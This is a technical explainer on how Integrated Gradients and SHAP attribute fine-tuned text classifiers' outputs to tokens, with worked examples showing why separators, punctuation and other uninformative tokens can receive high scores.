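# Integrated Gradients and SHAP on fine-tuned text classifiers, and why they can highlight uninformative tokens

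## What a fine-tuned text classifier reads, and what an attribution score claims

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or safe or unsafe for a message to a chatbot. Many classifiers are fine-tuned language models, which are neural networks trained first on large amounts of unlabelled text to learn general patterns, then more briefly on labelled examples. Their output depends on millions of learned numbers that people cannot interpret directly. Integrated Gradients and SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), both from 2017, are popular methods for explaining a single output. Each gives every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) a score for its share in the result. Software usually shows the scores as a heatmap by colouring each token. In a film review, the heatmap sometimes highlights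 a full stop, or the same marker that the software adds to every review, instead of expected words like "dull" or "superb".

### From a review to a probability

*BERT* (Devlin et al., 2018) introduced the Google model that is still the textbook case. Suppose a version of it classifies the review "Great cast, dull film."

The tokenizer, a fixed program that runs before the network, splits the review into six tokens: great, cast, a comma, dull, film and a full stop. (BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so the tokenizer splits rarer words into several pieces.) It then adds [CLS], for "classification", to the start of every text and [SEP], a separator, to the end. Reviews processed together must form a rectangular block of numbers, as course notes from Calvin University explain, so the software fills up the shorter ones with [PAD] tokens and marks this padding so that the network ignores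 it. [CLS], [SEP] and [PAD] are special tokens, which the tokenizer adds to the writer's text.

Each of the eight tokens then becomes an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. The embedding is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token's identity, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second text of a pair. A [SEP] at position 8 therefore has a different embedding from a [SEP] at position 200.

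Twelve layers follow. In each, attention moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. An attention head working on position *i* computes a weight for every position *j* available to it:

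$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$ are learned transformations of the vectors at positions *i* and *j*, and $d_k$ is the length of the key. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and the layer adds the result to the vector already at position *i*. After a few layers, the vector at "film" contains some information from "dull", and the vector at [CLS] contains some from every token.

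The classification head uses only the final vector at [CLS]. It multiplies that vector by a small weight matrix to get one raw score per label, called a logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. For example, logits of 1.5 for negative and −0.5 for positive become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

An attribution method can explain either a two-class classifier's logits or its predicted probability. Widening the gap between the two logits from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but widening it from 6 to 8 raises the probability only from 0.9975 to 0.9997. A word that widens the gap by 2 in both cases can therefore appear to have almost no effect in the second if the method explains the probability.

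The usual reason for reading the vector at [CLS] rather than at a word such as "dull", given in the Calvin notes, is that a word's vector has to carry information about that word, whereas the [CLS] vector has no purpose other than classification. However, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, Behrendt and colleagues showed that other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful information that the [CLS] vector discards.

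### Decoders read the other end

Meta's Llama models are decoders, whose attention runs in one direction only. A decoder's prediction at any position therefore depends only on the tokens at or before it (Kariyappa, Lécué et al., 2024, *Progressive Inference*). The vector of a [CLS] token at the front could contain no information about the review, so the classification head has to use a vector from the end of the text. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library's Llama classifier uses the last token that is not padding.

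According to Hugging Face's *Llama* page, the Llama tokenizer by default adds a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker before the text and nothing after it. The readout position of "Great cast, dull film." is therefore its full stop. The classification head computes the label from the final-layer vector at that position, which includes information the attention heads drew from the preceding words.

Code can misidentify the last real token. Sun's *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* corrects a 2026 case in which the code counted the real tokens and used that count as the position to read. This works if the padding is on the right. With padding on the left, the head read an earlier token and returned wrong logits without warning. If the film review had three [PAD] tokens in front of BOS and the six further tokens, the same error would make the head read the comma,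 before "dull" has appeared. A related problem affects Integrated Gradients, which feeds the network blended embeddings instead of token numbers. The library recognises padding by its token number. Without those numbers, according to Hugging Face, the head takes the last position in the row, which is a [PAD] if the padding is on the right.

### What fine-tuning changes, and who needs the reasons

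Before fine-tuning, the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful summary of a text, as Devlin and colleagues say in a footnote, because BERT's first round of training used it only to predict whether one passage follows another. Fine-tuning attaches the head, which for two labels has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, and adjusts these together with all 110 million parameters of the network. Devlin and colleagues needed only three passes over the labelled data for a set of standard language tasks. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) found that the vectors for different labels form clusters whose centres start close together and move apart as training proceeds. Fine-tuning can use any regularity in the training data that separates the labels, and nothing in the process favours the features that a person would call evidence.

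That is one reason operators of such systems want explanations. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, on reader comments from news sites to filter toxic content. The filter classified 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, but labelling every comment harmless would have scored 92%. It missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments and flagged 118 harmless ones. A moderator deciding whether to restore one of those 118 needs to know what in the comment triggered the filter, and Dhara and Sheth used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to find out. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) applies the same two methods, along with LIME, to a filter for fraudulent email.

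Explanations are especially needed for prompt-safety classifiers, which screen messages before they reach a chatbot. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, contrast "How to kill someone?" with "How to kill a computer process?". If a classifier blocks the second prompt, a reviewer will want to know whether the word "kill" was the reason. Auditors may also have to check a blocked prompt against company policy or the law. Islam and Surdeanu trained a classifier that marks the relevant words itself instead of relying on SHAP, because they considered that explanations computed after the fact may be unfaithful.

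### The question a score answers

*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual formal frame. A text is a list of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$, the classifier produces a score $f(t)$ for the label it predicts, and an attribution method returns one number $\phi_i$ for each token. This number, the attribution score, is a counterfactual measure of how much the token's presence changes the output compared with its absence. The attribution score is positive if the token raised the output and negative if the token lowered it.

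The simplest way to get an answer is to delete the token, run the classifier again and take the difference. Redundant words defeat it. In "a dull, boring film" the deletion of either adjective may leave the logit almost where it was, so that both get a score near zero, although the two of them together settle the label. Integrated Gradients and SHAP instead start from a reference input, which stands for absent information, and divide up the whole difference between the two outputs:

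$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(t) - f(t_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This property is called completeness. Integrated Gradients achieves it by adding up the output's sensitivity to each embedding along a path from the reference input to the text. SHAP achieves it by masking many subsets of the tokens and averaging the change that each token makes. Both methods require choosing what represents an absent token. For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the original paper on Integrated Gradients, suggests all-zero embeddings, while Zafar and colleagues replace dropped words with the vocabulary's "unknown" token.

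Suppose the logit for "negative" is 1.5 on the film review and 0.3 on the reference input. The method then has 1.2 to distribute, and the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| [CLS] | great | cast | , | dull | film | . | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

As expected, "dull" pushes towards the negative label and "great" pushes against it. The separator gets half of the total. Each score applies only to one classifier, one text and one reference input, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that the token is evidence for the label in general.

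### Sensible heatmaps and correct ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

If the negative reviews in the training data all came from a website that ends every text with a full stop, and the positive ones from a site that leaves it out, training could produce a classifier that uses only the full stop. For the review "Great cast, dull film.", removing the full stop would then flip the label, while replacing "dull" with "superb" would not. A heatmap that highlights "dull" would therefore be wrong despite looking sensible. The correct heatmap would highlight only the full stop, even though that looks like an error.

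Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional tool that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would do better at their task with this tool than without it, because the odd-looking heatmaps would warn them of errors, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the classifier's computation. So users' approval of an explanation, or their success with it, can't establish that it is faithful. Expert inspection can't either, since someone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is unattainable, and call for measuring degrees of faithfulness to judge whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and kind of input.

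Plausibility and faithfulness are easy to confuse when the results look good. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, chose sentiment classification partly because people have strong intuitions about it. On film reviews, one simple gradient method ranked "mess", "slick" and "disturbing" at the top and "the" and "michael" near the bottom. That ranking is plausible, but to test its faithfulness they had to remove the high-scoring words and measure how far accuracy fell. Such tests are proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

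### The puzzle of the separator

Published studies include high attribution scores for tokens that seem uninformative. Dhara and Sheth list "to" and "http" among the eight tokens with the highest Integrated Gradients scores for a harmless comment that their filter classified correctly, with "to" in third place. *An Explainable System for Offensive Content Detection in Nastaliq Urdu* (2026) reports a high SHAP score for a function word and interprets it as a sign that the classifier responds partly to the statistical habits of offensive comments and not only to their content. That interpretation may well be correct, because a function word, a web link or a full stop can be more common under one label than under the other, and a classifier can use the difference.

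[SEP] occurs in every text of every class, so its presence by itself gives no evidence for either label. It can still receive a high attribution score, because the score compares the text with a reference input and not with texts of the other class. If the reference lacks a separator, the score depends on a contrast between inputs with and without [SEP], which the training data never contained.

Even if [SEP] is uninformative by itself, it can carry information about the review. Its position depends on the review's length, which may correlate with the label. From the first layer on, the vector at [SEP] also mixes in information from the words around it, which later layers can use. A score of 0.6 could therefore reflect something the classifier uses, or it could be a by-product of distributing a fixed total over eight tokens. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*,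 a survey of some 150 studies, noted that much of BERT's attention goes to [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation, and that the functions of special tokens were not yet well understood. They also warned that many researchers leave these tokens out of their analysis of attention, and that conclusions drawn from the words alone are not warranted if attention to the omitted tokens matters for the output. The same applies to a heatmap that hides its special tokens, even though it will look more sensible.

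## How Integrated Gradients scores the tokens of a text

### The gradient and where it fails

A gradient measures how fast a neural network's output changes when an input number changes slightly, and the software used to train the network can calculate it for every input number. In a text classifier, the input numbers are those of the token embeddings, so each token in the smaller BERT has a gradient of 768 numbers. Gradient × Input, a one-step attribution method, turns this list into a score by taking its dot product with the token's embedding, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. If the classifier were a plain weighted sum of its inputs, this score would be the token's exact contribution to the output.

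Fine-tuned classifiers are not weighted sums, and their gradients can vanish. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates the problem with a function of a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero, so the function rises steadily from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, then stays at 1. Suppose the reference input is 0 and the actual input is 2. The output rises by 1 entirely because of *x*, but the gradient at 2 is 0 because the function is flat there. Potts adds in *Analysis methods in NLP*, his Stanford course slides, that Gradient × Input also gives 0 because it multiplies the input by that gradient.

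A predicted probability close to 1 also barely changes when the input changes slightly, so in a film review with a dozen words of praise, all of them can get scores near zero.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients measures the gradient at every point on a straight line from the reference input to the text. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token *i*, $r_i$ the embedding in the same place in the reference input, and *F* the classifier's output. The score of token *i* is

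$$\phi_i = (x_i - r_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} F\big(r + \alpha (x - r)\big)\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient for that token as α goes from 0 (the reference input) to 1 (the text). The dot product multiplies this average by the change in the token's embedding from the reference input to the text. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the total rise in the output.

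Completeness takes three lines to prove. Let $g(\alpha) = F(r + \alpha(x - r))$ be the output at point α of the line. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - r_i) \cdot \nabla_{x_i} F\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$\sum_i \phi_i = g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(r)$$

The completeness proof relies on the integral of a derivative equalling the total change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* assumed that this holds for any continuous function with a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, object that Cantor's staircase meets both conditions but climbs from 0 to 1 with a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so its gradients add up to 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point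 of the path. The problem does not arise for BERT, because it uses the smooth function GELU in place of ReLU.

Completeness determines the sum of the attributions, but not how that sum is divided among the variables. Take $F = x_1 x_2$, with the reference at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 1). The straight-line path attributes 1/2 to each variable. A path that first raises $x_1$ to 1 and then raises $x_2$ attributes everything to $x_2$, because the output stays at 0 while $x_1$ changes. The attributions sum to 1 on both paths, so choosing the straight line requires a separate argument.

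### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who wrote *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, had found no experiment that could tell a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from the effects of unnatural test inputs. They argued instead from axioms, which are properties that they thought a good method should have:

- Sensitivity(a): if the input and the reference differ in one variable and the outputs differ, that variable gets a nonzero score.
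- Sensitivity(b), or the dummy axiom: a variable on which the function does not depend at all gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however their internal calculations differ.
- Linearity: if a function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two variables never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they get equal scores.

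Integrated Gradients satisfies all five as well as completeness. Gradient × Input fails sensitivity(a), as the saturation example proves.

The dummy axiom requires zero credit for a token only if the output is independent of that token's embedding whatever the other tokens are. [PAD] tokens that the software has masked correctly meet this condition, but [SEP] doesn't, because attention can carry some of the vector at [SEP] to every other position, including [CLS]. The axiom therefore allows an uninformative [SEP] to receive half of the total attribution. The symmetry axiom doesn't rule this out either, because it applies only to variables that can be swapped without changing the output. The variables here are single numbers in the embeddings, 6,144 of them for an eight-token review, and swapping two of them will nearly always change the output.

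The original argument for the uniqueness of Integrated Gradients relied on a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, according to which only path methods (those that add up gradients along some path) satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. It combined this theorem with a proof that the straight line is the only path that also preserves symmetry.

Neither part holds as first stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, show that the economic theorem covers only costs that never fall as demand grows and shares that are never negative, whereas a classifier's output can fall as well as rise along the path. Without those restrictions, a method that uses a path that doubles back also satisfies the axioms, even though it can give a negative score to an input that never lowers the output. They exclude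 such paths by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if no input ever lowers the output as it moves away from the reference. The remaining methods average over one or more paths that never double back.

Lerma and Lucas construct a path that is straight when the two inputs have equal starting values and equal final values, and curved otherwise. This path satisfies the symmetry axiom because the axiom applies only when the path is straight. They call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) adds the requirement that scores stay the same when an input's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. With this requirement, Integrated Gradients is the only symmetric method that uses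 a single path without backtracking.

The restriction to a single path matters because the Shapley value, on which SHAP rests, averages over many paths and also satisfies the original axioms. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with the reference at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the line. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective", and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists. The corrected theorems are sound, but they take the reference input as given and concern functions of several numbers in general. They do not establish whether a high score for a full stop reflects how a classifier uses full stops.

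### From embeddings to a heatmap

To apply the formula to "Great cast, dull film.", the user starts with the embeddings of its eight tokens, including [CLS] and [SEP]. The user also chooses a reference input of the same shape, usually a row of [PAD] embeddings according to *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021).

The program then places *m* evenly spaced points on the line from the reference to the input. At point *k*, every embedding is *k*/*m* of the way from its reference to its actual value. With 50 points, the embedding for "dull" is halfway between [PAD] and "dull" at point 25, where it matches no word in the vocabulary. The Discretized variant instead steps through the embeddings of real words. The standard method moves all eight embeddings together, while the Sequential variant moves one word at a time.

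At each point the program runs the classifier and calculates the gradients. The exact integral becomes a sum:

$$\hat\phi_i = (x_i - r_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} F\Big(r + \frac{k}{m}(x - r)\Big)$$

With all-zero reference embeddings and *m* = 1, this is Gradient × Input.

The user has to choose whether *F* is a logit or a probability. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, mention the argument that a probability reflects a class's standing relative to the other classes, whereas a single logit does not. Suppose that the special token [SEP] contributes 0.6 to both the "negative" and "positive" logits. A heatmap for the negative logit will highlight [SEP], although it has no effect on the gap between the logits, which alone determines the probabilities in a two-class classifier. By linearity, the score of [SEP] for the gap is 0.6 −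 0.6 = 0. Explaining the gap therefore removes the score a token gets for raising both logits equally, and also avoids the flat stretches of the probability function.

*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) also tests the loss, a measure of how far the prediction is from the correct label. A token that improves the prediction lowers the loss, so it gets a negative score.

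Each token now has 768 products, one for each number in its embedding, but a heatmap shows a single score per token. Adding up the products gives the dot product in the formula and preserves completeness. Taking their mean divides every score by 768, which keeps the ranking and the signs but makes the total 768 times too small. The L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares, changes the ranking. If embeddings had only two numbers, a token with products of 3.0 and −2.9 would have a sum of 0.1 and a norm of about 4.2, while a token with products of 0.5 and 0.5 would have a sum of 1.0 and a norm of about 0.7. The norm ranks the first token far higher even though its effects almost cancel. It also discards the sign, so a reader can't see which label the token supports.

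Finally, the program combines the scores of tokens that belong to the same word. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) used a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning a focus on pursuing goals. Its tokenizer split "unmotivated" into three tokens, and the researchers added the three scores. Adding them preserves the sum of the scores across the text, whereas averaging them or taking the largest would not.

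Software often alters the scores again for display. Aghababaei and colleagues set scores to zero if their sign was opposite to the overall rating, merged words such as "not" and "lazy" using the sentence's grammar, hid scores below the average and left punctuation uncoloured. These changes make the heatmaps easier to read, but they also hide any high score that a full stop received.

Processing the scores can also make a token with a score of zero appear to matter. Example code by Potts adds up the products for each token, subtracts the text's mean score from every token's score and rescales the result. In the invented heatmap for the film review, the scores add up to 1.2 and their mean is 0.15. Subtracting the mean would change the comma's score from 0 to −0.15, making the comma appear to count against the negative label. In the code's own example, the start marker is identical in the text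 and the reference input, so its score is exactly zero before the subtraction. When a special token is highlighted, it therefore helps to check the raw sums first.

### The completeness gap

A finite number of steps only approximates the integral. Since the exact total is known from two runs of the classifier, the error in the total is easy to measure:

$$\text{completeness gap} = \sum_i \hat\phi_i - \big(F(x) - F(r)\big)$$

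*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the size of this gap equals the error of the numerical integral, taken over all inputs together. Captum, an attribution library for the neural network framework PyTorch, has an option to return the gap with the scores, documented on its *Integrated Gradients* page. Studies usually express the gap as a percentage of the exact total. This percentage can be misleadingly large if the text and the reference input produce nearly the same output, because the exact total is then close to zero.

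*The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* (Makino, Asazuma and colleagues, 2024) explains why the gap can be large. The gradient is close to zero along most of the line and changes sharply in a few places that differ from text to text. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 between α = 0.145 and α = 0.155 and is flat everywhere else. With ten steps, no point falls on the rise, so the scores add up to 0. With twenty steps, one point falls on it, at 0.15. The gradient along the line is 100 there, and multiplying it by the weight of 1/20 gives a total of 5 instead of 1. With fifty steps, the nearest points are at 0.14 and 0.16, so the total is 0 again. With a hundred steps, the total happens to be exactly 1. More steps give a better result in the long run, but a particular increase can make it worse.

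### How many steps are enough

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which tested no transformers, reported that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct value. It advised users to check the sum and add steps if necessary. It used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network because that network was highly nonlinear.

Makino and colleagues fine-tuned the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on three datasets, two of news texts and one of short film-review sentences. They measured the gap on 100 texts for each of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. For the large BERT on one of the news datasets, about 60 of the 100 texts came within 5% by 100 steps, and 98 did so by 1,000. In each combination, 95 to 100 texts came within 5% by 1,000 steps. A few texts never settled, and some still had gaps of more than 700% at 5,000 steps. These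 counts are somewhat optimistic because they record the first time a text came within 5%, and the gap sometimes grew again afterwards.

In the examples that Makino and colleagues inspected, the errors were uneven across the text. The scores of certain tokens changed greatly with the number of steps, and some tokens were credited with contributions they didn't make. Using too few steps can therefore highlight an irrelevant token. They advise choosing the number of steps separately for each text, doubling it until the gap settles.

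Captum uses 50 steps by default. In the large-BERT test, about 40 of the 100 texts needed more than twice that many. Captum also defaults to Gauss–Legendre integration, which places its points unevenly and weights them. Makino and colleagues found that the simple sum over evenly spaced points was consistently more accurate.

Other studies have used a fixed number of steps for each model. Aghababaei and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 300. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 for the larger language models Falcon, Llama and Mistral, and 1,000 for Qwen, whose gap shrank more slowly. A fixed number is convenient, but it may be too small for the occasional text whose gradient changes sharply. *XU-RS* (2026) varied the number within one calculation, using 512 points for 123 of its 128 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five.

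Each step requires running the classifier and calculating a gradient. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) used Integrated Gradients in a detector for texts altered to fool a classifier. Going from 10 to 100 steps raised the detector's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.803 to 0.839, but increased the time per text from 0.04 to 0.30 seconds. Two other tests showed little benefit from adding steps. Aghababaei and colleagues removed the highest-scoring words and measured how much the output changed, and their curves for different step counts, from 50 upwards, were almost identical. Bastings and colleagues checked whether the top scores fell on tokens known to determine the label, and found that 1,000 steps gave little improvement over 100.

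A small gap is necessary for accurate scores but does not guarantee them, since one token's score can be too high by as much as another's is too low. Some methods close the gap by design. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides an output among a transformer's layers. It credits each step with the change in output across that step, so the credits add up to the correct total for any number of steps. A version for tokens would still have to divide each step's change among the tokens. With only a few steps, it could produce the correct total and still give [SEP] credit that belongs to "dull".

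## How SHAP scores the tokens of a text

### The Shapley value

SHAP treats each token as either present or masked, whereas Integrated Gradients moves every token gradually from the reference input to the text. SHAP divides the credit by a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among its players, given how much each group of them could have earned without the others. For a text classifier, the players are tokens. A coalition *S* is a subset of the tokens left in place with the others masked, and its value *v*(*S*) is the classifier's output on the partly masked text.

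When token *i* joins a coalition, the output changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. The Shapley value averages this change over all coalitions of the other tokens. For a text of *M* tokens,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

If the tokens of a fully masked text are unmasked one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in *S* are already unmasked when token *i*'s turn comes. The score is therefore the token's average contribution over all possible orders.

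Suppose a text has three tokens, "not", "good" and a comma, and the output is the logit for "positive". The output is 0 with every token masked, 2 with only "good" unmasked, −0.5 with only "not" unmasked and −1.5 with both words unmasked. The comma never changes it. When "good" is added before "not", it contributes 2. When it is added after "not", it changes the output from −0.5 to −1.5, a contribution of −1. Each case covers half of the orders, so "good" scores the average, 0.5. Likewise, "not" contributes −0.5 when added before "good" and −3.5 when added after it, so it scores −2. The comma scores 0, and the three scores add up to −1.5, as completeness requires.

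Even in this simple case, "good" gets a positive score although it counts against the positive label in the full text, where masking it would raise the logit from −1.5 to −0.5. The score is positive because the average includes texts without "not".

### A comma on its own

Now suppose that the comma alone, with both words masked, gives an output of 0.6 instead of 0. Everything else stays the same. The contributions in the six possible orders are:

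| Order of unmasking | "not" | "good" | comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| not → good → comma | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| not → comma → good | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| good → not → comma | −3.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| good → comma → not | −3.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| comma → not → good | −1.1 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| comma → good → not | −3.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | −2.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The comma now scores 0.2, although deleting it from the full text, or from a text with only one of the two words, still doesn't change the classifier's output. Its entire score comes from one off-distribution input, a comma surrounded by masks. Reviewers don't write such texts, so nothing in fine-tuning makes the classifier's output for this input meaningful. The two words' scores each drop by 0.1, which offsets the comma's 0.2.

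The size of this effect depends on the length of the text, because the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, 1/*M*. In a text of 20 tokens, a comma that adds 0.6 only when it is alone would get 0.6/20 = 0.03. A full stop that adds 0.6 whenever at most nine of the other 19 tokens are present would get 0.3, even if it had no effect in any fuller version of the text. The effect of deleting a token from the actual text gets only one-twentieth of the weight in that token's score.

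### What the axioms guarantee

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and supported it with a uniqueness theorem. They considered explanations that consist of a constant plus one score for every feature present, and required three properties:

- Local accuracy: the constant and the scores add up to the model's output on the actual input. If the constant is the output on the fully masked text, this is completeness.
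- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, its score doesn't fall.

Only the Shapley values satisfy all three. Game theory textbooks usually derive the same values from completeness, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom. Integrated Gradients also satisfies these four axioms in its own setting.

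The theorem takes the masking method as given. In the first version of the example, the comma contributes nothing to any coalition, so the axioms require its score to be 0. In the second version they require a score of 0.2, so the 0.2 is not a calculation error and a better estimator would not remove it.

Lundberg and Lee originally defined a coalition's value as the model's expected output given the features in the coalition. For "not" with the rest hidden, that would be the average output over realistic texts with "not" in that place. This average is difficult to compute, so they proposed approximations that assume the features are independent. For text, the SHAP library instead replaces hidden tokens with a mask marker. According to the documentation, its text masker, the component that hides tokens, returns a single version of each text, with no averaging. The off-distribution credit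 in the comma example comes from this substitution, not from Shapley's formula. The original definition has a drawback too, because it can credit a comma that the classifier ignores if commas tend to occur in texts with words that the classifier does use.

### KernelSHAP and sampling error

The exact formula requires the classifier's output for every coalition, so a text of *M* tokens takes 2<sup>*M*</sup> runs. "Great cast, dull film." has six tokens of its own and takes 64 runs, while a text of 30 tokens takes more than a billion.

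KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for the constant and the token scores whose sums best match the classifier's outputs on masked texts. "Best" means the smallest weighted sum of squared errors, where a coalition of |*S*| tokens has the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the fully masked text and the full text, so the fit must match both exactly. With these weights, the fitted scores are the Shapley values. For the three-token text, the six remaining coalitions each have a weight of 1/3, and the regression again gives −2.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The fit predicts 0.4 for "good" alone, but the classifier outputs 2. They differ because a sum of separate scores cannot represent how "not" reverses the effect of "good".

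In a text of 20 tokens, a coalition of one token has a weight of 0.05, while a coalition of ten has a weight of about one millionth. There are far more coalitions of ten, but their total weight is less than a fifth of the total for the 20 single tokens. Nearly empty and nearly complete texts therefore strongly influence the fit, although nearly empty texts are among the least natural inputs.

Running the regression on all coalitions still takes time proportional to 2<sup>*M*</sup> + *M*<sup>3</sup>, so for longer texts KernelSHAP uses a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee repeated the estimate 200 times for one feature in each of two decision trees, one with 10 inputs and one that used 3 of its 100 inputs. For the same number of model runs, KernelSHAP was more accurate than estimating each feature's Shapley value separately from random samples. The experiment supports ranking KernelSHAP above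 separate sampling, but decision trees are much simpler than fine-tuned language models, so it doesn't show how many runs a film review needs.

The permutation explainer in SHAP's *API Reference* approximates Shapley values by averaging over random orders instead of all possible ones, which introduces sampling error. In this example, the comma contributes 0.6 in a third of the six orders and 0 in the rest, so its true value is 0.2. After ten random orders, the typical error of its score is 0.09, almost half of the true value. After 1,000 orders it is 0.009, since halving the error takes four times as many orders.

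Checking completeness doesn't reveal this error. The contributions of the three tokens add up to −1.5 in every order, so their averages do too, however few orders the program has tried. KernelSHAP also forces its scores to add up to the correct total. With Integrated Gradients, a wrong total shows that the steps are too coarse, but with these two SHAP estimators, poor scores can still add up to the right total. The user has to repeat the calculation with different random samples and check whether the highlighted tokens stay the same.

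### The Partition explainer

For text, the SHAP library by default uses the Partition explainer, which doesn't sample coalitions at random. It first merges the tokens into a tree of groups that roughly follows the structure of the sentence. Then it works down from the top and divides the credit at each fork between two groups, *A* and *B*, as if they were the only two players:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A \cup B) - v(B)\big]$$

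The explainer repeats this inside *A*, once with all of *B* masked and once with all of *B* in place, and does the same inside *B*. The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. The explainer never combines part of one group with part of another, so according to SHAP, the total credit of a group of closely related features doesn't depend on how the model behaves when only part of the group is masked.

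Grouping can increase the credit for punctuation, though. Suppose the tree for the three-token text puts "not" and "good" in one group and leaves the comma by itself. The comma is then one of two players instead of one of three. Its contribution is 0.6 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its Owen value is 0.3, compared with a Shapley value of 0.2. The Owen values for "not" and "good" are −2.15 and 0.35.

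*shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, a Chinese-language walkthrough of versions 0.39 and 0.40 of the library, gives a longer example, "What a great movie! if you have no taste." The tree separates the two clauses and then splits the final full stop from the words of its clause. Each of these forks has a weight of 1/2, so the text in which the full stop is the only visible token gets a weight of 1/4. In the Shapley value for the sentence's 11 tokens, that text would get a weight of 1/11. If a classifier responds oddly to a lone full stop, the tree more than doubles the effect of that response on the score.

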